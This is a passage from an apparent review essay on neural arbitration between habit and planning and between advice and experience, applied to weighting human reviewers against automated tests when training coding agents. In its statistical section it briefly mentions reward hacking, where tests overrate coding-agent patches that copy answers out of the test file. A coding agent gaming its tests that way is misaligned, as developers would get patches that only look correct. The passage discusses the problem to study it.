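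### A larger test, with mixed results

Ding tested the reliability account on many more people, using a variant of the two-step task that Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011. Players choose a yellow or a blue spaceship. The yellow ship flies to the red planet 70% of the time and to the green planet 30%, while the blue ship does the reverse. The ship then lands on one of the planet's two landing pads, where the player finds either gems or worthless rocks.

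Suppose a player takes the yellow ship, ends up on the green planet by accident and finds gems there. A habit learner will tend to take the yellow ship again, because that choice led to gems. A planner will switch to the blue ship, which is more likely to reach the green planet. Researchers can therefore estimate how much someone plans by measuring how strongly their next choice depends on whether the last flight took its usual route.

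Ding varied three kinds of prediction error. Changing the size of the rewards made the habit system's reward prediction errors larger or smaller, and changing how predictable the landing pads were did the same for state prediction errors. Ding also varied the planner's own reward prediction errors, which the 2014 arbiter does not use, by changing what the chance of gems depended on. In one session it depended on the landing pad, and in another it depended only on the ship, whichever planet the ship reached. A planner that assigns values to places will predict rewards badly when they depend only on the ship.

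The table gives one-tailed p-values for the differences Ding expected. "Choices" means the direct measure of how people responded to unusual flights, and "weights" means estimates from a model with separate weights for each condition.

| People should plan more when | Choices, 452 people | Choices, 226 people | Weights, 452 people | Weights, 226 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit's reward errors are large | < 0.0001 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | 0.15 |
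| State prediction errors are small | 0.009 | 0.056 | 0.067 | 0.41 |
| The planner's reward errors are small | < 0.0001 | 0.008 | < 0.0001 | 0.002 |

All twelve differences went in the expected direction, which is some evidence that the brain works this way. The result for habit's errors is the most convincing because it was strong in both samples' choices. However, the estimated weights did not clearly replicate it. Ding suggests the second sample may have been too small.

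The weak effect of state prediction errors is informative because this task, unlike the coin game, could change the planner's reliability without changing its earnings. The two pads on a planet paid off equally often, so making them unpredictable lowered only the planner's reliability, and this made little difference. Ding offers an explanation that would be consistent with the theory, which is that the pads had no bearing on which ship to choose, so people may have given them little attention. That is plausible, but it also implies that an arbiter responds only to prediction errors that matter for the choice.

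The strong result in the bottom row has a simpler explanation than reliability. When rewards depend only on the ship, even a perfect planner who had worked this out would ignore the planet, so the measure of planning would fall because people understood the task. The order of the sessions may also have mattered in the larger sample. Everyone played the version with rewards tied to the ship first, and only about half of the 1,028 people who finished it completed the other version.

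Ding also tested whether people plan when it is worth the time. If they do, they should plan more when the two ships are close in value, because better information is then more likely to change the choice. Neither sample showed a clear difference. This is only weak evidence against the theory of Keramati and colleagues, which was meant to explain how habits form over long training. It is even less informative about the proposal of Kool and colleagues, because planning and habit earned equally well in Ding's task, so an arbiter that compares earnings would not have favored either.

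### Why a matching brain signal is not enough

To find a region that tracks reliability, researchers fit an arbitration model to someone's choices. They use the model to estimate each controller's reliability on every trial, then search the brain scans for places where activity rises and falls with those estimates.

Several of these findings have held up. Kim and colleagues again found that the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex tracked the reliability of both controllers. They compared the 2014 model with a new one that included complexity, using brain coordinates from the earlier study so that they could not pick a location that suited their own data. The new model matched the activity better, and the reliability signal was weaker when people had four options. Heo and colleagues scanned 28 people and found the two prediction errors in the expected places, with state prediction errors in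 the insula and dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and reward prediction errors in the ventral striatum. *Neural arbitration between social and individual learning systems*, a study of how people weigh advice, also found activity that overlapped with the 2014 prefrontal region.

None of this establishes that the prefrontal signal sets the weights. A region could receive or record information about which controller is in charge without influencing it, just as a speedometer tracks a car's speed almost perfectly without affecting it.

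The signal may also represent something else that changes along with reliability. In Kim and colleagues' data, the prefrontal region most closely followed the higher of the two reliabilities. Suppose habit has a reliability of 0.8 and planning 0.3, and later the values are reversed. The higher value is 0.8 both times, so an arbiter couldn't use it alone to decide which controller to favour. It would, however, be a good measure of a person's confidence that they understand the game. An arbiter could work out which controller to favour from the separate signals for each one, but those signals could also feed into a general sense of confidence.

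The connectivity result from 2014 comes closer to showing a mechanism, since it links the supposed arbiter to the controller it is thought to restrain. It is still a correlation, and a third region could be driving both. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it "is not known" how neurons use these signals to carry out arbitration.

### Interfering with the brain

Stronger evidence would come from changing the activity of the supposed arbiter and seeing whether control shifts between habit and planning. The lesion studies in rats damage the habit system instead. That damage will leave planning in control under almost any rule for sharing control, so these studies are weak evidence for any particular rule.

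Weissengruber and colleagues (2019) ran a more direct test in people, passing weak electrical currents through the scalp over the left ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, where the 2014 study had found reliability signals. Excitatory and inhibitory stimulation shifted the balance between planning and habit in opposite directions, and the effects depended on which of the two the task favoured. Simple disruption of planning would not easily explain a shift in both directions. This is good evidence that the region influences the balance, but currents applied to the scalp spread through a fairly wide area, and a shift in the balance doesn't show whether the region was calculating reliability.

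*Dopamine Enhances Model-Based over Model-Free Choice Behavior* reports that drugs can also shift the balance toward model-based choice. But dopamine affects much of the brain, so a drug could strengthen planning itself without affecting an arbiter.

Two studies of monkeys from 2025 show how hard it is to tell these possibilities apart. *Contribution of amygdala to dynamic model arbitration under uncertainty* examines a different pair of controllers, one that learns which object is rewarded and one that learns which movement is rewarded. Monkeys with damage to the ventral striatum relied more on movements and responded faster. A fault in arbitration might explain this, but the researchers could explain it without one, by changing a single parameter of their model. They point out that learning about objects may take more effort, and that the ventral striatum helps animals exert effort, so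 the monkeys with damage may have relied on movements because doing so was easier.

In *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning is causally supported by Anterior Cingulate Cortex and Striatum*, experimenters stimulated the brains of two monkeys and modelled their choices as a mixture of working memory and reinforcement learning. Stimulating the striatum changed how strongly both animals learned from correct choices, but clearly changed the balance between the two strategies in only one. Stimulating the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, made the animals explore more. Researchers who recorded only which options the monkeys chose could easily have mistaken such changes in learning for a change in arbitration.

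The most convincing experiment would vary a controller's reliability while stimulating the prefrontal region. If the region sets the weights by reliability, stimulation should change how strongly people respond to a controller's errors, as well as how much they plan on average.

### Are there really two controllers?

Everything so far assumes that habit and planning are separate systems, which some researchers doubt. In the original two-step experiment, with 17 people, Daw and colleagues expected the ventral striatum to reflect only the habit system's prediction errors, but it reflected both systems' predictions, in about the proportions that best explained people's choices. They took this as a challenge to the idea of a separate habit learner.

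The task's results can also be misleading. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits*, simulated players with various strategies and found that habit-like strategies can look like planning under some conditions. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, showed that fairly small changes to the design can make a pure habit learner respond to unusual flights as researchers expect a planner to.

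Feher da Silva and Hare argued the opposite in 2020, that a planner with a wrong idea of the task can look partly habitual. For example, the player who found gems on the green planet might conclude that the yellow ship now flies there, and so take it again. A researcher would count this choice as habit, although she planned it using a mistaken idea of the ship's route. A group of such players could look like a mixture of planning and habit even if none of them used cached values. In their later work, as Ding describes it, people who received detailed instructions as a story mostly planned and showed no sign of habit. Feher da Silva and Hare also argued that the supposed reward prediction errors in the striatum might just be a response to the reward itself, since a surprising reward raises both signals.

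Ding's reply rests on an unusually large imaging sample of 179 people, who also received detailed instructions with a story. Using patterns from a separate group of 678 people, Ding sorted them by their choices and reaction times:

| Apparent strategy | People |
|---|---|
| Mostly planning | 44 |
| Mostly habit | 33 |
| A mixture | 40 |
| Neither | 62 |

Ding looked for prediction errors in the striatum of the 117 people in the first three groups, controlling for the size of the reward. The habit system's prediction errors correlated with activity in the right caudate, and the planning system's correlated with activity in the left ventral striatum. This is reasonable but not decisive evidence against the claim that the striatum responds only to reward. The habit result was significant in a small cluster within the caudate (p = 0.025), but only suggestive when Ding averaged over the whole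 region (p = 0.073).

Ding also found that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region that represents what options are worth, carried the habit system's values in all four groups, even the planners. The planning system's values showed up clearly only in people who mostly planned. Ding takes this as a sign that the habit system runs all the time and that an arbiter restrains it when planning is better, which fits the 2014 connectivity result.

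The large sample doesn't resolve the bad-map objection. Ding sorted people by the same kind of behaviour whose meaning is in dispute, so a person who plans with the wrong map could still be put in the habit group. The imaging has a related problem, because in Ding's model the habit system learns the size of rewards, while the planning system learns only whether a reward came. A person who plans but cares about the size of rewards might therefore produce some of the brain activity that the model attributes to habit.

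Collins and Cockburn (2020) object that two controllers are too few, and the experiments give this some support. Over a third of Ding's participants fitted neither description. In Kim and colleagues' winning model, the habit system had a separate set of cached values for each colour of coin, and it switched sets when a different colour became the most valuable. This lets the "habit" system adapt to a new goal at once, an ability that the two-controller account attributes to planning.

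Another objection concerns the arbiter's inputs. Miller and colleagues argue that habits may not need values, because repeating an action could strengthen it whether or not it brings reward. Repetition alone would also explain why overtrained rats keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want. But a habit of this kind predicts no reward, so it can't produce the reward prediction errors that the 2014 arbiter uses to calculate reliability. The value signals in Ding's scans suggest that the brain learns values without planning, but they don't show that those values drive habits. Ding accepts that the habits of overtrained rats and the model-free choices of people in the two-step task may depend on different mechanisms.

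Some of the objections weaken the idea of weighting by reliability more than others. If people plan with several maps, they still have to decide which map to trust, and recent prediction errors would be a sensible guide. But if habits are mere repetition, the brain needs some other way to decide when to override them. There is good evidence that people change how they make decisions when the predictability of rewards changes, and that lateral prefrontal activity varies with the estimated reliabilities, though much of this evidence comes from O'Doherty, Lee and their collaborators. There is much weaker evidence that the brain calculates reliability from two separate streams of errors, as the equations describe, and that this calculation sets the weights.

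## How do people weigh advice against their own experience?

People use their own experience in both habit and planning, but they also learn from advice. Combining advice with experience is the closest human parallel to training an agent on both human judgment and measured reward. A person giving advice may be well informed, mistaken or dishonest, while a record of outcomes has no motives but may reflect luck.

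Brain imaging suggests that people learn how far to trust an adviser in much the same way as they learn which option brings rewards. Two neighbouring parts of the anterior cingulate cortex seem to handle the two kinds of learning, and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex combines the results when a person chooses.

People are biased judges of an adviser's record, though. In *The Behavioral and Neural Mechanisms Underlying the Tracking of Expertise* (Boorman, O'Doherty and colleagues, 2013), 25 volunteers bet on whether various agents, some human and some computer algorithms, would correctly predict the rise or fall of an imaginary asset. Each agent had a fixed accuracy, so the best way to learn it was to count how often the agent was right. But the volunteers also gave an agent credit, before they saw the outcome, for making the prediction they would have made themselves. When they agreed with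 a prediction, they gave a person more credit than an algorithm if it was correct and penalized the person less if it was wrong. An arbiter that scores its sources this way will tend to give more weight to advisers who repeat its existing estimates, even though their advice adds the least.

### A lottery with an unreliable adviser

In *Neural arbitration between social and individual learning systems* (2020), 48 volunteers played a lottery in a brain scanner. On each of 160 trials, an adviser in a short video held up a blue or green card to recommend a colour. The player predicted which colour would win, bet one to ten points on that prediction, and then saw the winning card.

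The advisers had information that was correct 80% of the time, but they had a financial incentive to help in some periods and mislead in others. The videos came from earlier face-to-face games, so the advisers had been trying to help or mislead someone. Players could also learn from past cards which colour was winning more often. Both sources had stable and volatile periods, which the researchers varied independently. Overall, the two were about equally informative. The advice was right on 56% of trials, and the corresponding average for the colours was 55%.

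The researchers analysed data from 38 players after excluding ten others, six of them because of equipment malfunctions. Players predicted less accurately and bet less in volatile periods, and they followed the advice less often when the adviser was volatile. These effects were larger for changes in the adviser than for changes in the cards.

To explain the choices, the researchers used a model that learns at three levels. For the adviser, it estimates whether the current advice is correct, how inclined the adviser is to help, and how quickly that inclination is changing. It does the same for the cards. The weight on the advice is then a ratio of precisions:

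weight on advice = ζ π(advice) / [ζ π(advice) + π(cards)]

π is the precision of each source's prediction, and ζ is a bias that multiplies the precision of the advice, however reliable the adviser has been. If ζ is 1, there is no bias. A prediction that something will happen with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), so its precision is 1 / [p(1 − p)].

Suppose the adviser holds up a blue card, and the player expects the advice to be right 60% of the time. The player's own experience suggests a 70% chance of green, and so a 30% chance of blue. The advice has a precision of 1 / 0.24, or 4.17, and the player's experience has a precision of 1 / 0.21, or 4.76. The player then uses the weights to average the two estimates for blue, 0.6 and 0.3. The average fitted bias was 1.03 on a logarithmic scale, which makes ζ about 2.8.

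| | No bias (ζ = 1) | Typical bias (ζ = 2.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the advice | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| Estimated chance of blue | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Favoured colour | Green | Blue |

The typical bias is therefore large enough to make a player follow an adviser who seems less reliable than the player's own experience. The bias also varied widely between people, from a ζ of about 0.8 (a slight bias toward one's own experience) at one standard deviation below the average to nearly 10 at one standard deviation above.

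Precision in this formula measures how predictable a source is, not how often it is right. An adviser who is right 10% of the time has a precision of 11.1, the same as one who is right 90% of the time. This is sensible, because the player can do the opposite of what a consistent liar recommends. Less sensibly, precision never falls below 4, even for an adviser who is right exactly half the time. If the player's own experience is 90% reliable, this useless adviser still gets 26% of the weight when the player has no bias toward advice, and about half with the typical bias.

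### Why do people favour advice?

The bias might not be a mistake. Players were told that the adviser would "on average have better information than you", so it was reasonable to start out trusting the advice. The advice was barely more informative than the cards, but players would have needed many trials to discover that. The experiment also did not test recommendations from a non-human source, so players may simply have favoured the information they had seen most recently.

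Advice can also change how people value the results of following it. *The Neural Basis of Following Advice* (Biele, Rieskamp and colleagues, 2011) found that a single piece of advice, given before people started learning, had a lasting influence on their choices. The best explanation was that people valued the outcomes of recommended options more positively. For example, if an option pays 0.5 and the recommendation adds a bonus of 0.2, the person learns as if it had paid 0.7. This bias is harder to correct than giving advice too much weight, because it distorts the outcomes that could have shown the advice was bad.

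People do not favour the social source in every experiment. *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation* discusses an "alleged egocentric bias", in which people learn more slowly from a demonstrator's choices than from their own outcomes. Participants in its experiments saw the choices only in abstract form, and the paper suggests that richer social signals might reverse the bias. The lottery players, who watched a video of a real person, favoured the social source, but the two tasks differ in too many other ways to attribute this to the video.

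### What the lottery shows about arbitration

The researchers compared nine models, which combined three ways of learning with three ways of choosing: using the advice, the cards, or both. The three-level model that used both had the highest probability, 0.63. The next most probable model, at 0.15, also used both but did not track how quickly the sources were changing. The three-level model's estimates also helped to explain the bets. Players bet more when the weight favoured the advice and less when the adviser seemed volatile.

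The right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and part of the midbrain were more active when players gave more weight to their own experience, while the amygdala and the orbitofrontal cortex were more active when they gave more weight to the advice. In several regions, including the midbrain and amygdala, activity followed this weighting more closely than it followed the size of the bet. If bets are a fair measure of confidence, these signals reflect more than how confident players felt.

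The model comparison is good evidence that people combine advice with experience. It is weaker evidence that they keep adjusting the weight they give each, because none of the nine models combined the two with a fixed weight.

### Do the weights really change?

Charpentier, Wu and colleagues (2024) included a fixed weight in *Heterogeneity in strategy use during arbitration between experiential and observational learning*. They tested 126 people online and then another 493. Participants had to work out which of two tokens, orange or blue, was more likely to be worth points.

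On each of 160 trials, participants watched another player choose one of two boxes and receive a token. They knew this player had been told which token was better but was still learning which box tended to contain it, so if the player kept returning to a box that usually gave orange tokens, orange was probably the better colour. Participants then chose a token themselves and saw how many points it earned. The other player was a simple learning algorithm, although participants had been told it was a person.

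The researchers varied how predictable each source was. A box gave its usual colour either 80% or 60% of the time, and the better token paid off either 80% or 60% of the time. The better token also changed at least once in every block of 20 trials. The task was hard, and people chose the better token on only 58% of trials in the first study and 60% in the second. When observation and experience pointed to different tokens, people on average followed each about half the time.

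People did respond to uncertainty. When the boxes had recently given inconsistent results, people relied less on observation. When their own results had been inconsistent, they relied less on experience and more on observation. They also relied more on experience after earning more than 25 points on a trial. This last effect is hard to justify as a response to reliability, because a token that earns nothing is as informative about which colour is better as one that earns points.

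Charpentier and colleagues fitted five models to each person's choices. One used only experience and another only observation. A baseline model covered habits that have nothing to do with learning, such as preferring the left side. The two remaining models mixed the predictions of observation and experience:

P(orange) = w P(orange from observation) + (1 − w) P(orange from experience)

In the fixed mixture, each person has one value of w for the whole task. In the dynamic model, Charpentier and colleagues recalculate it on every trial:

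w = 1 / [1 + exp(−(R(observation) − R(experience) + δ))]

R is the reliability of each source, and δ is a personal preference for observation. Reliability depends on the size of the latest prediction error, and for experience the model also adds the points just won, divided by 100. Suppose observation has a reliability of 0.5 and δ is zero. If the participant won 60 points on the last choice, with a scaled error of 0.2, experience has a reliability of 0.4 and observation gets 52% of the weight. With 90 points and the same error, observation would get 45%.

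The table compares the models. AIC measures how badly a model fits, plus a penalty for extra parameters, so lower is better. Each cell gives the first study's result, then the second's.

| Model | Average AIC | Accuracy on unseen choices | People it fitted best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline habits | 215.7, 219.8 | 52.1%, 51.1% | 19.8%, 16.8% |
| Experience only | 207.7, 204.9 | 53.9%, 55.2% | 16.7%, 4.9% |
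| Observation only | 197.2, 194.8 | 56.9%, 57.5% | 31.8%, 19.3% |
| Fixed mixture | 191.0, 186.0 | 59.3%, 60.7% | 11.1%, 32.5% |
| Dynamic arbitration | 191.2, 187.1 | 59.5%, 60.8% | 20.6%, 26.6% |

Both mixtures clearly beat the other models on average but are almost tied with each other. The fixed mixture has a slightly better AIC in both studies, while the dynamic model predicts unseen choices slightly better. The last column suggests that people use different strategies. If they all used the same one, even a small difference in average AIC would add up to strong evidence over 493 people.

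### What the near tie means

A fixed weight could do so well, even though people's behaviour clearly changed with uncertainty, because an uncertain source loses influence even if its weight stays the same. Suppose w is 0.5, observation gives orange a 90% chance of being better, and experience gives it 30%. The combined estimate is 60%, so the person leans toward orange. If the boxes become less predictable and observation now gives orange only 60%, the combined estimate falls to 45% and the person leans toward blue. This switch could look like a loss of trust in observation, even though w is still 0.5.

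The best evidence that the weight changes is therefore that people relied more on observation when their own results were inconsistent. A fixed mixture does not easily explain this, because with fixed weights, doubt about experience should reduce the influence of experience without increasing that of observation. The effect was larger among the people whom the dynamic model fitted best, but that comparison is partly circular because the researchers had sorted people by how well the model fitted them.

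The near tie doesn't rule out dynamic arbitration in everyone else either, because the study tested only one version of it. That version calculates reliability from only the latest error, whereas the arbiter from the 2014 coin game averages errors over many trials. It also assumes that everyone's weight is equally sensitive to a change in reliability. A more flexible model could multiply the difference in reliability by a personal sensitivity, k. A person with k = 0 would have a fixed weight, a person with k = 1 would match the dynamic model, and neither model would fit someone in between very well. We would learn more about how people arbitrate by estimating k than by sorting them into two groups.

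So far, some people seem to adjust their weights from trial to trial, while many don't, or don't adjust them enough for this task to detect. The proportions are uncertain because the share best described by a fixed mixture nearly tripled between the two studies. The dynamic group improved fastest after the better token changed, and simulations also favoured their strategy. But Charpentier and colleagues had designed the dynamic model to be the best strategy for this task, so its advantage might be smaller in other tasks.

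The researchers also looked for personality differences among 568 of the participants. People in the dynamic group scored higher on a measure of trait anxiety than the baseline group, the opposite of what the researchers had expected from earlier work on anxiety and uncertainty. The result needs replication, because this part of the study was exploratory and the groups' total scores on the standard trait anxiety questionnaire did not differ significantly.

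### Copying an action or inferring a goal

People can also use the same social information in different ways. Imagine ordering food abroad from a menu you can't read, an example from Gonzalez and Chang, in *Arbitrating Computational Models of Observational Learning*. You could copy the order of the person in front of you, or you could work out what that person likes and order accordingly. Charpentier, Iigaya and O'Doherty (2019), in *Neuro-computational account of arbitration between imitation and emulation during human observational learning*, call the first strategy imitation and the second emulation. (Some researchers use "emulation" differently. *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* uses it for learning from the rewards that other people receive.)

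Their participants watched another person choose between slot machines that produced tokens in three colours. That person knew which colour was valuable. Each machine displayed its chances of producing each colour, and on each trial one machine was unavailable. When the unavailable machine changed, the action the person had been repeating might no longer be the best way to get the valuable token, which let the researchers tell imitation from emulation.

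Imitation should work less well when the valuable token changes often, because the other person's actions become less consistent. Emulation should work less well when the machines have similar chances of producing each colour, because a choice then reveals less about the goal. People's behaviour fitted both predictions. In the first group of 30, the average weight on emulation was 0.60 when the token changed often and the machines were clearly different, but 0.47 when the token was stable and the machines were similar. In a second group of 30, the averages were 0.55 and 0.43.

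The arbitration model predicted 76.5% of choices in the first group and 74.9% in the second, compared with about 71% for the best imitation model and 68% for the best emulation model. None of the nine models registered before the second study was a fixed mixture, so these results, like those from the lottery, don't show whether arbitration predicts choices better than a fixed mixture would.

The brain scans suggest that arbitration may depend more on the reliability of emulation than on that of imitation. Activity in the right ventrolateral prefrontal cortex tracked the reliability of emulation in both groups, but a signal for the reliability of imitation appeared only in the first. Gonzalez and Chang warn that brain-imaging studies often have too few participants to detect real effects, so the missing signal could still exist. But in the model the researchers chose, the reliability of emulation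 determines the weights of both strategies. Such an arbiter needs to check only emulation, the more demanding strategy, and can fall back on imitation when emulation does badly.

### What prediction errors leave out

An arbiter that learns only from prediction errors would treat two sources with the same track record alike. People don't always do this. Boorman and colleagues' volunteers judged people and algorithms differently, which looks like prejudice. The lottery researchers describe an earlier control task in which treating sources differently seems more reasonable. The adviser was blindfolded and drew cards from prepared decks, so the advice could be right or wrong but not deliberately helpful or misleading. Players in this task did not seem to track how quickly the advice was changing, whereas players in the main lottery did. Players' beliefs about the source appear to have changed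 how they learned from its errors.

Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) studied such beliefs directly in *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning*. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what someone else wants and believes. The researchers recruited 321 people for four experiments with an online game. Players had to reach a treasure chest, but a coloured barrier could block the way, and only one of several wizards had the amulet that opened it. At each step, a player could spend one point to watch another character move or three points to move themselves. Asking a wizard for the amulet took five points.

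Watching another character who knows where the amulet is can save a player from asking the wrong wizards. But if that character is heading for a chest with no barrier, it has no need for an amulet and its route reveals nothing about who has it. The researchers' model therefore considers the character's possible goals and beliefs, and calculates the expected cost of watching:

cost of watching = Σ p [cost of the steps watched + cost of finishing afterwards]

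Here p is the probability of each combination of goal and belief. Suppose a player would lose 35 points by searching alone, and each step spent watching another character loses one point. If the character needs the amulet, watching for three steps will show the player which wizard is right, and the player will then lose only 20 more points. If it doesn't, the player will find that out after two steps and still lose 35 more. When the two possibilities are equally likely, the expected loss from watching is 0.5 × 23 + 0.5 × 37 = 30 points, so the player should watch. If there is only a 10% chance that the character needs the amulet, the expected loss is 35.6, and the player should search alone, even though the character knows the way equally well in both cases.

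The model closely matched how long people watched, with an agreement of 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Three simpler models, which left out the reasoning about goals and beliefs, the comparison of costs, or both, reached at most 0.21. The match is more impressive because the researchers chose the model's settings in advance instead of fitting them to people's behaviour. People watched more than the model predicted, perhaps out of curiosity or caution.

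In the fourth experiment, players could watch either an expert or a novice who didn't know which wizard had the amulet. They knew which was which but did not always prefer the expert. When there were few wizards and the novice was standing near one, people tended to watch the novice, because its next moves would show whether it had found the amulet. When there were many wizards, they switched to the expert. A single expertise score for each character would not explain that reversal.

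Ying and colleagues conclude that people do not arbitrate by reliability alone. The reversal supports this, but they did not test an arbiter that learns from prediction errors, and their game gave such an arbiter little to learn from. Players saw each map once, and the model carries nothing over between rounds. The game also measures when people seek social information, not how they weigh advice that conflicts with their experience. The study is therefore stronger evidence that people can judge a source without a track record than that they ignore a track record when they have one.

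Knowing an adviser's goals is especially useful when those goals change. Suppose someone expects an adviser to be right 80% of the time and moves that estimate a fifth of the way toward each new result. If the adviser starts to lie, the estimate falls to 64% after one lie, 51% after two and 41% after three. The person therefore keeps trusting the adviser until the third lie, when the estimate drops below 50%. Someone who knows that the adviser is now paid to mislead can stop trusting the advice before hearing any of it.

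Beliefs about motives can be wrong too, and prediction errors are one way to find out, but only if people eventually learn the right answer. In the lottery, people saw the winning card on every trial, so they could tell whether the adviser had been right. There may be no equivalent when a coding agent's reviewers disagree with its tests.

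## When is weighting by reliability the right rule?

The standard way to combine a noisy source with a precise one is to weight each by its precision, which statisticians call inverse-variance weighting. *Experimentally disambiguating models of sensory cue integration* (Scarfe, 2022) describes it as the most popular theory of how people combine sight, touch and other senses. It is the best possible weighted average under four conditions. Reviewers and tests may not meet all four, and the damage depends on which condition fails.

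### The best average of two estimates

Suppose a patch has a true quality θ, in points. A human judgment h and a measured reward m each equal θ plus a random error that averages zero, with variances V(h) and V(m). Let w now be the weight on measured reward:

estimate = w m + (1 − w) h

If the two errors are independent, the variance of this estimate is

w² V(m) + (1 − w)² V(h)

The variance is lowest where its slope with respect to w is zero, which happens when w V(m) = (1 − w) V(h). Solving for w gives

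w = V(h) / [V(h) + V(m)]

This is the precision of measured reward divided by the total precision. The precision of the combined estimate is the sum of the two.

Suppose human judgment has a variance of 4 and measured reward has a variance of 0.25. Their precisions are 0.25 and 4, so measured reward gets 4 / 4.25 of the weight, or 16/17. The combined estimate has a variance of 1 / 4.25, or about 0.235.

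That is much better than human judgment alone, but barely better than measured reward alone. *Reliability-Based Weighting of Visual and Vestibular Cues in Displacement Estimation* notes that averaging helps most when the two variances are equal, in which case it halves the variance. Scarfe replotted a well-known experiment in which people judged an object's height by sight and touch. At three of the four levels of visual noise, judgments that used both senses looked no more precise than those that used the better sense alone. So when one source is far more precise than the other, the important decision is whether to trust the more precise source at all.

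The derivation relies on four conditions:

- **Same target.** Both sources estimate one quantity, in the same units. If a developer rescales the tests from 0–10 to 0–1 and leaves the reviewers' scale alone, the tests' variance falls a hundredfold and their weight rises for no good reason.
- **No bias.** Each source is right on average.
- **Independent errors.** When one source scores a patch too high, the other is no more likely to do so.
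- **Correct variances.** The arbiter knows how much random error each source really has.

Scarfe complains that experiments on the senses usually take such conditions for granted.

### How much bias is too much?

Keep human judgment unbiased, but suppose measured reward is too high by b points on average. The expected squared error of the mixture is then

error = w² [b² + V(m)] + (1 − w)² V(h)

With w at 16/17, this comes to 0.886 b² + 0.235. Human judgment alone has an error of 4, so the mixture is worse once b² exceeds 4.25. This threshold always equals the sum of the two variances. Here it corresponds to a bias of about 2.06 points, barely more than the standard deviation of one reviewer's score.

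Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators*, give the weight that minimises the error when the size of the bias is known. For independent errors, it is

w = V(h) / [b² + V(h) + V(m)]

| Bias b | Error with w = 16/17 | Best weight on measured reward | Error with the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.94 | 0.24 |
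| 1 | 1.12 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 3.78 | 0.48 | 2.06 |
| 3 | 8.21 | 0.30 | 2.79 |
| 5 | 22.38 | 0.14 | 3.45 |

At a bias of 3, inverse-variance weighting produces about twice the error of ignoring the tests. Giving the tests a weight of 0.30 is better than either, because they have so little random error that they reduce the error from 4 without them to about 2.8. If the developer also knew the direction of the bias, they could subtract it and return to a weight of 16/17.

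Making the biased source more precise makes the final score more repeatable but less accurate. If more tests of the same kind cut measured reward's variance from 0.25 to 0.01, its weight rises to 0.998, and the error at a bias of 3 rises from 8.2 to 9.0.

### Estimating the bias from the scores

The best weight depends on b, which the developer doesn't know. Oberst and colleagues study the same problem in medicine, where researchers may have a small randomised trial and a large set of patient records. The trial gives an unbiased but noisy estimate of a treatment's effect. The records give a precise estimate, but it may be biased if the treated patients differed from the untreated ones.

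The squared gap between the two estimates can stand in for b², but it is an unreliable measure of bias because the gap also contains the random error of both sources. If the tests score a patch 3 points higher than the reviewer does, the tests get a weight of 0.30. In this example, the gap has a standard deviation of 2.06 points even when there is no bias, so a single gap of 2 points is weak evidence of bias. Chance can also hide a bias. If the tests are biased upward by 3 points and the reviewer happens to score 3 points too high as well, the gap is zero and the tests get a weight of 0.94.

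Oberst and colleagues show that other methods share this problem. No way of combining the two estimates beats the unbiased one at every size of bias, unless the researchers know something more. In a simulation with two equally precise estimates, the gap method helped as long as the bias was below about two standard errors. It then did harm, as did the other methods they compared. For nearly all of them, the harm peaked at a moderate bias of between three and five standard errors. When the bias was very large, the gap method recovered because the gap was too big to mistake for noise. Oberst and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to combine the estimates when substantial bias is likely.

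Training produces thousands of scored patches, so a developer seems better placed than a medical researcher to measure bias, but the bias that is easy to measure is harmless in GRPO. If the tests scored every patch 3 points too high, the average gap over 100 patches would reveal the bias to within about 0.2 points. But GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so adding 3 points to every attempt changes nothing. Bias does harm when it varies between attempts, as when tests overrate patches that copy answers out of the test file. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) separates these two kinds of bias mathematically. An average over all patches will mostly miss the harmful kind, and to measure it the developer must already suspect which patches to look at.

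As with patches A and B, the scores alone don't show which source is wrong, even when the gap between them is measured perfectly. Suppose tests score patches of a certain kind exactly 3 points higher than reviewers do, on average. If the tests are biased, they should get 30% of the weight. If the tests are unbiased and the reviewers are 3 points too harsh, the same formula with the roles reversed gives the tests 98%.

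### Shared errors and false precision

Reviewers and tests can also be wrong in the same cases. A reviewer may give a higher score because every test passed, or the reviewer and the test writer may both have forgotten about leap years.

The cost is easiest to see with two equally noisy sources. If each has variance V and their errors have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

V (1 + ρ) / 2

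With V at 4, averaging reduces the variance to 2 if the errors are independent, to 3 if ρ is 0.5, and not at all if ρ is 1. (The same formula, extended to more sources, limits what developers can gain by adding more reward models trained on similar data.)

With unequal variances, a much smaller correlation can remove the whole gain. The best weight on measured reward becomes

w = [V(h) − C] / [V(h) + V(m) − 2C]

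where C is the covariance of the errors, the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. In the example, the standard deviations are 2 and 0.5, so C is simply ρ. At a correlation of 0.25, the formula gives measured reward a weight of exactly 1, and human judgment adds nothing. An arbiter that assumes independence and keeps using 16/17 would do worse than the tests alone once the correlation passes 0.13. These figures assume that the tests are unbiased. If they aren't, a reviewer may still be valuable, but not one who has looked at the test results first.

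The developer also can't detect shared errors from the scores. Afrin and Shihab prove this by showing that if the true quality were higher by some amount and every judge's error were lower by the same amount, all the scores would stay the same. When the reviewer and the tests both give a patch 8 points, the developer can't tell from their agreement whether its quality is 8, or 5 with both sources 3 points too high.

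The last condition, correct variances, is easy to break with a verifier, because repeated runs of the same tests give almost the same score. A better measure would be how much the score changes when another competent programmer writes the tests. Suppose that variance is 9, but the arbiter uses 0.25. The tests then get a weight of 16/17, and the expected squared error is about 8.0, nearly as large as the error from a bias of 3. In both cases, the arbiter gives the tests far more weight than their accuracy justifies.

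### Does the brain meet the conditions?

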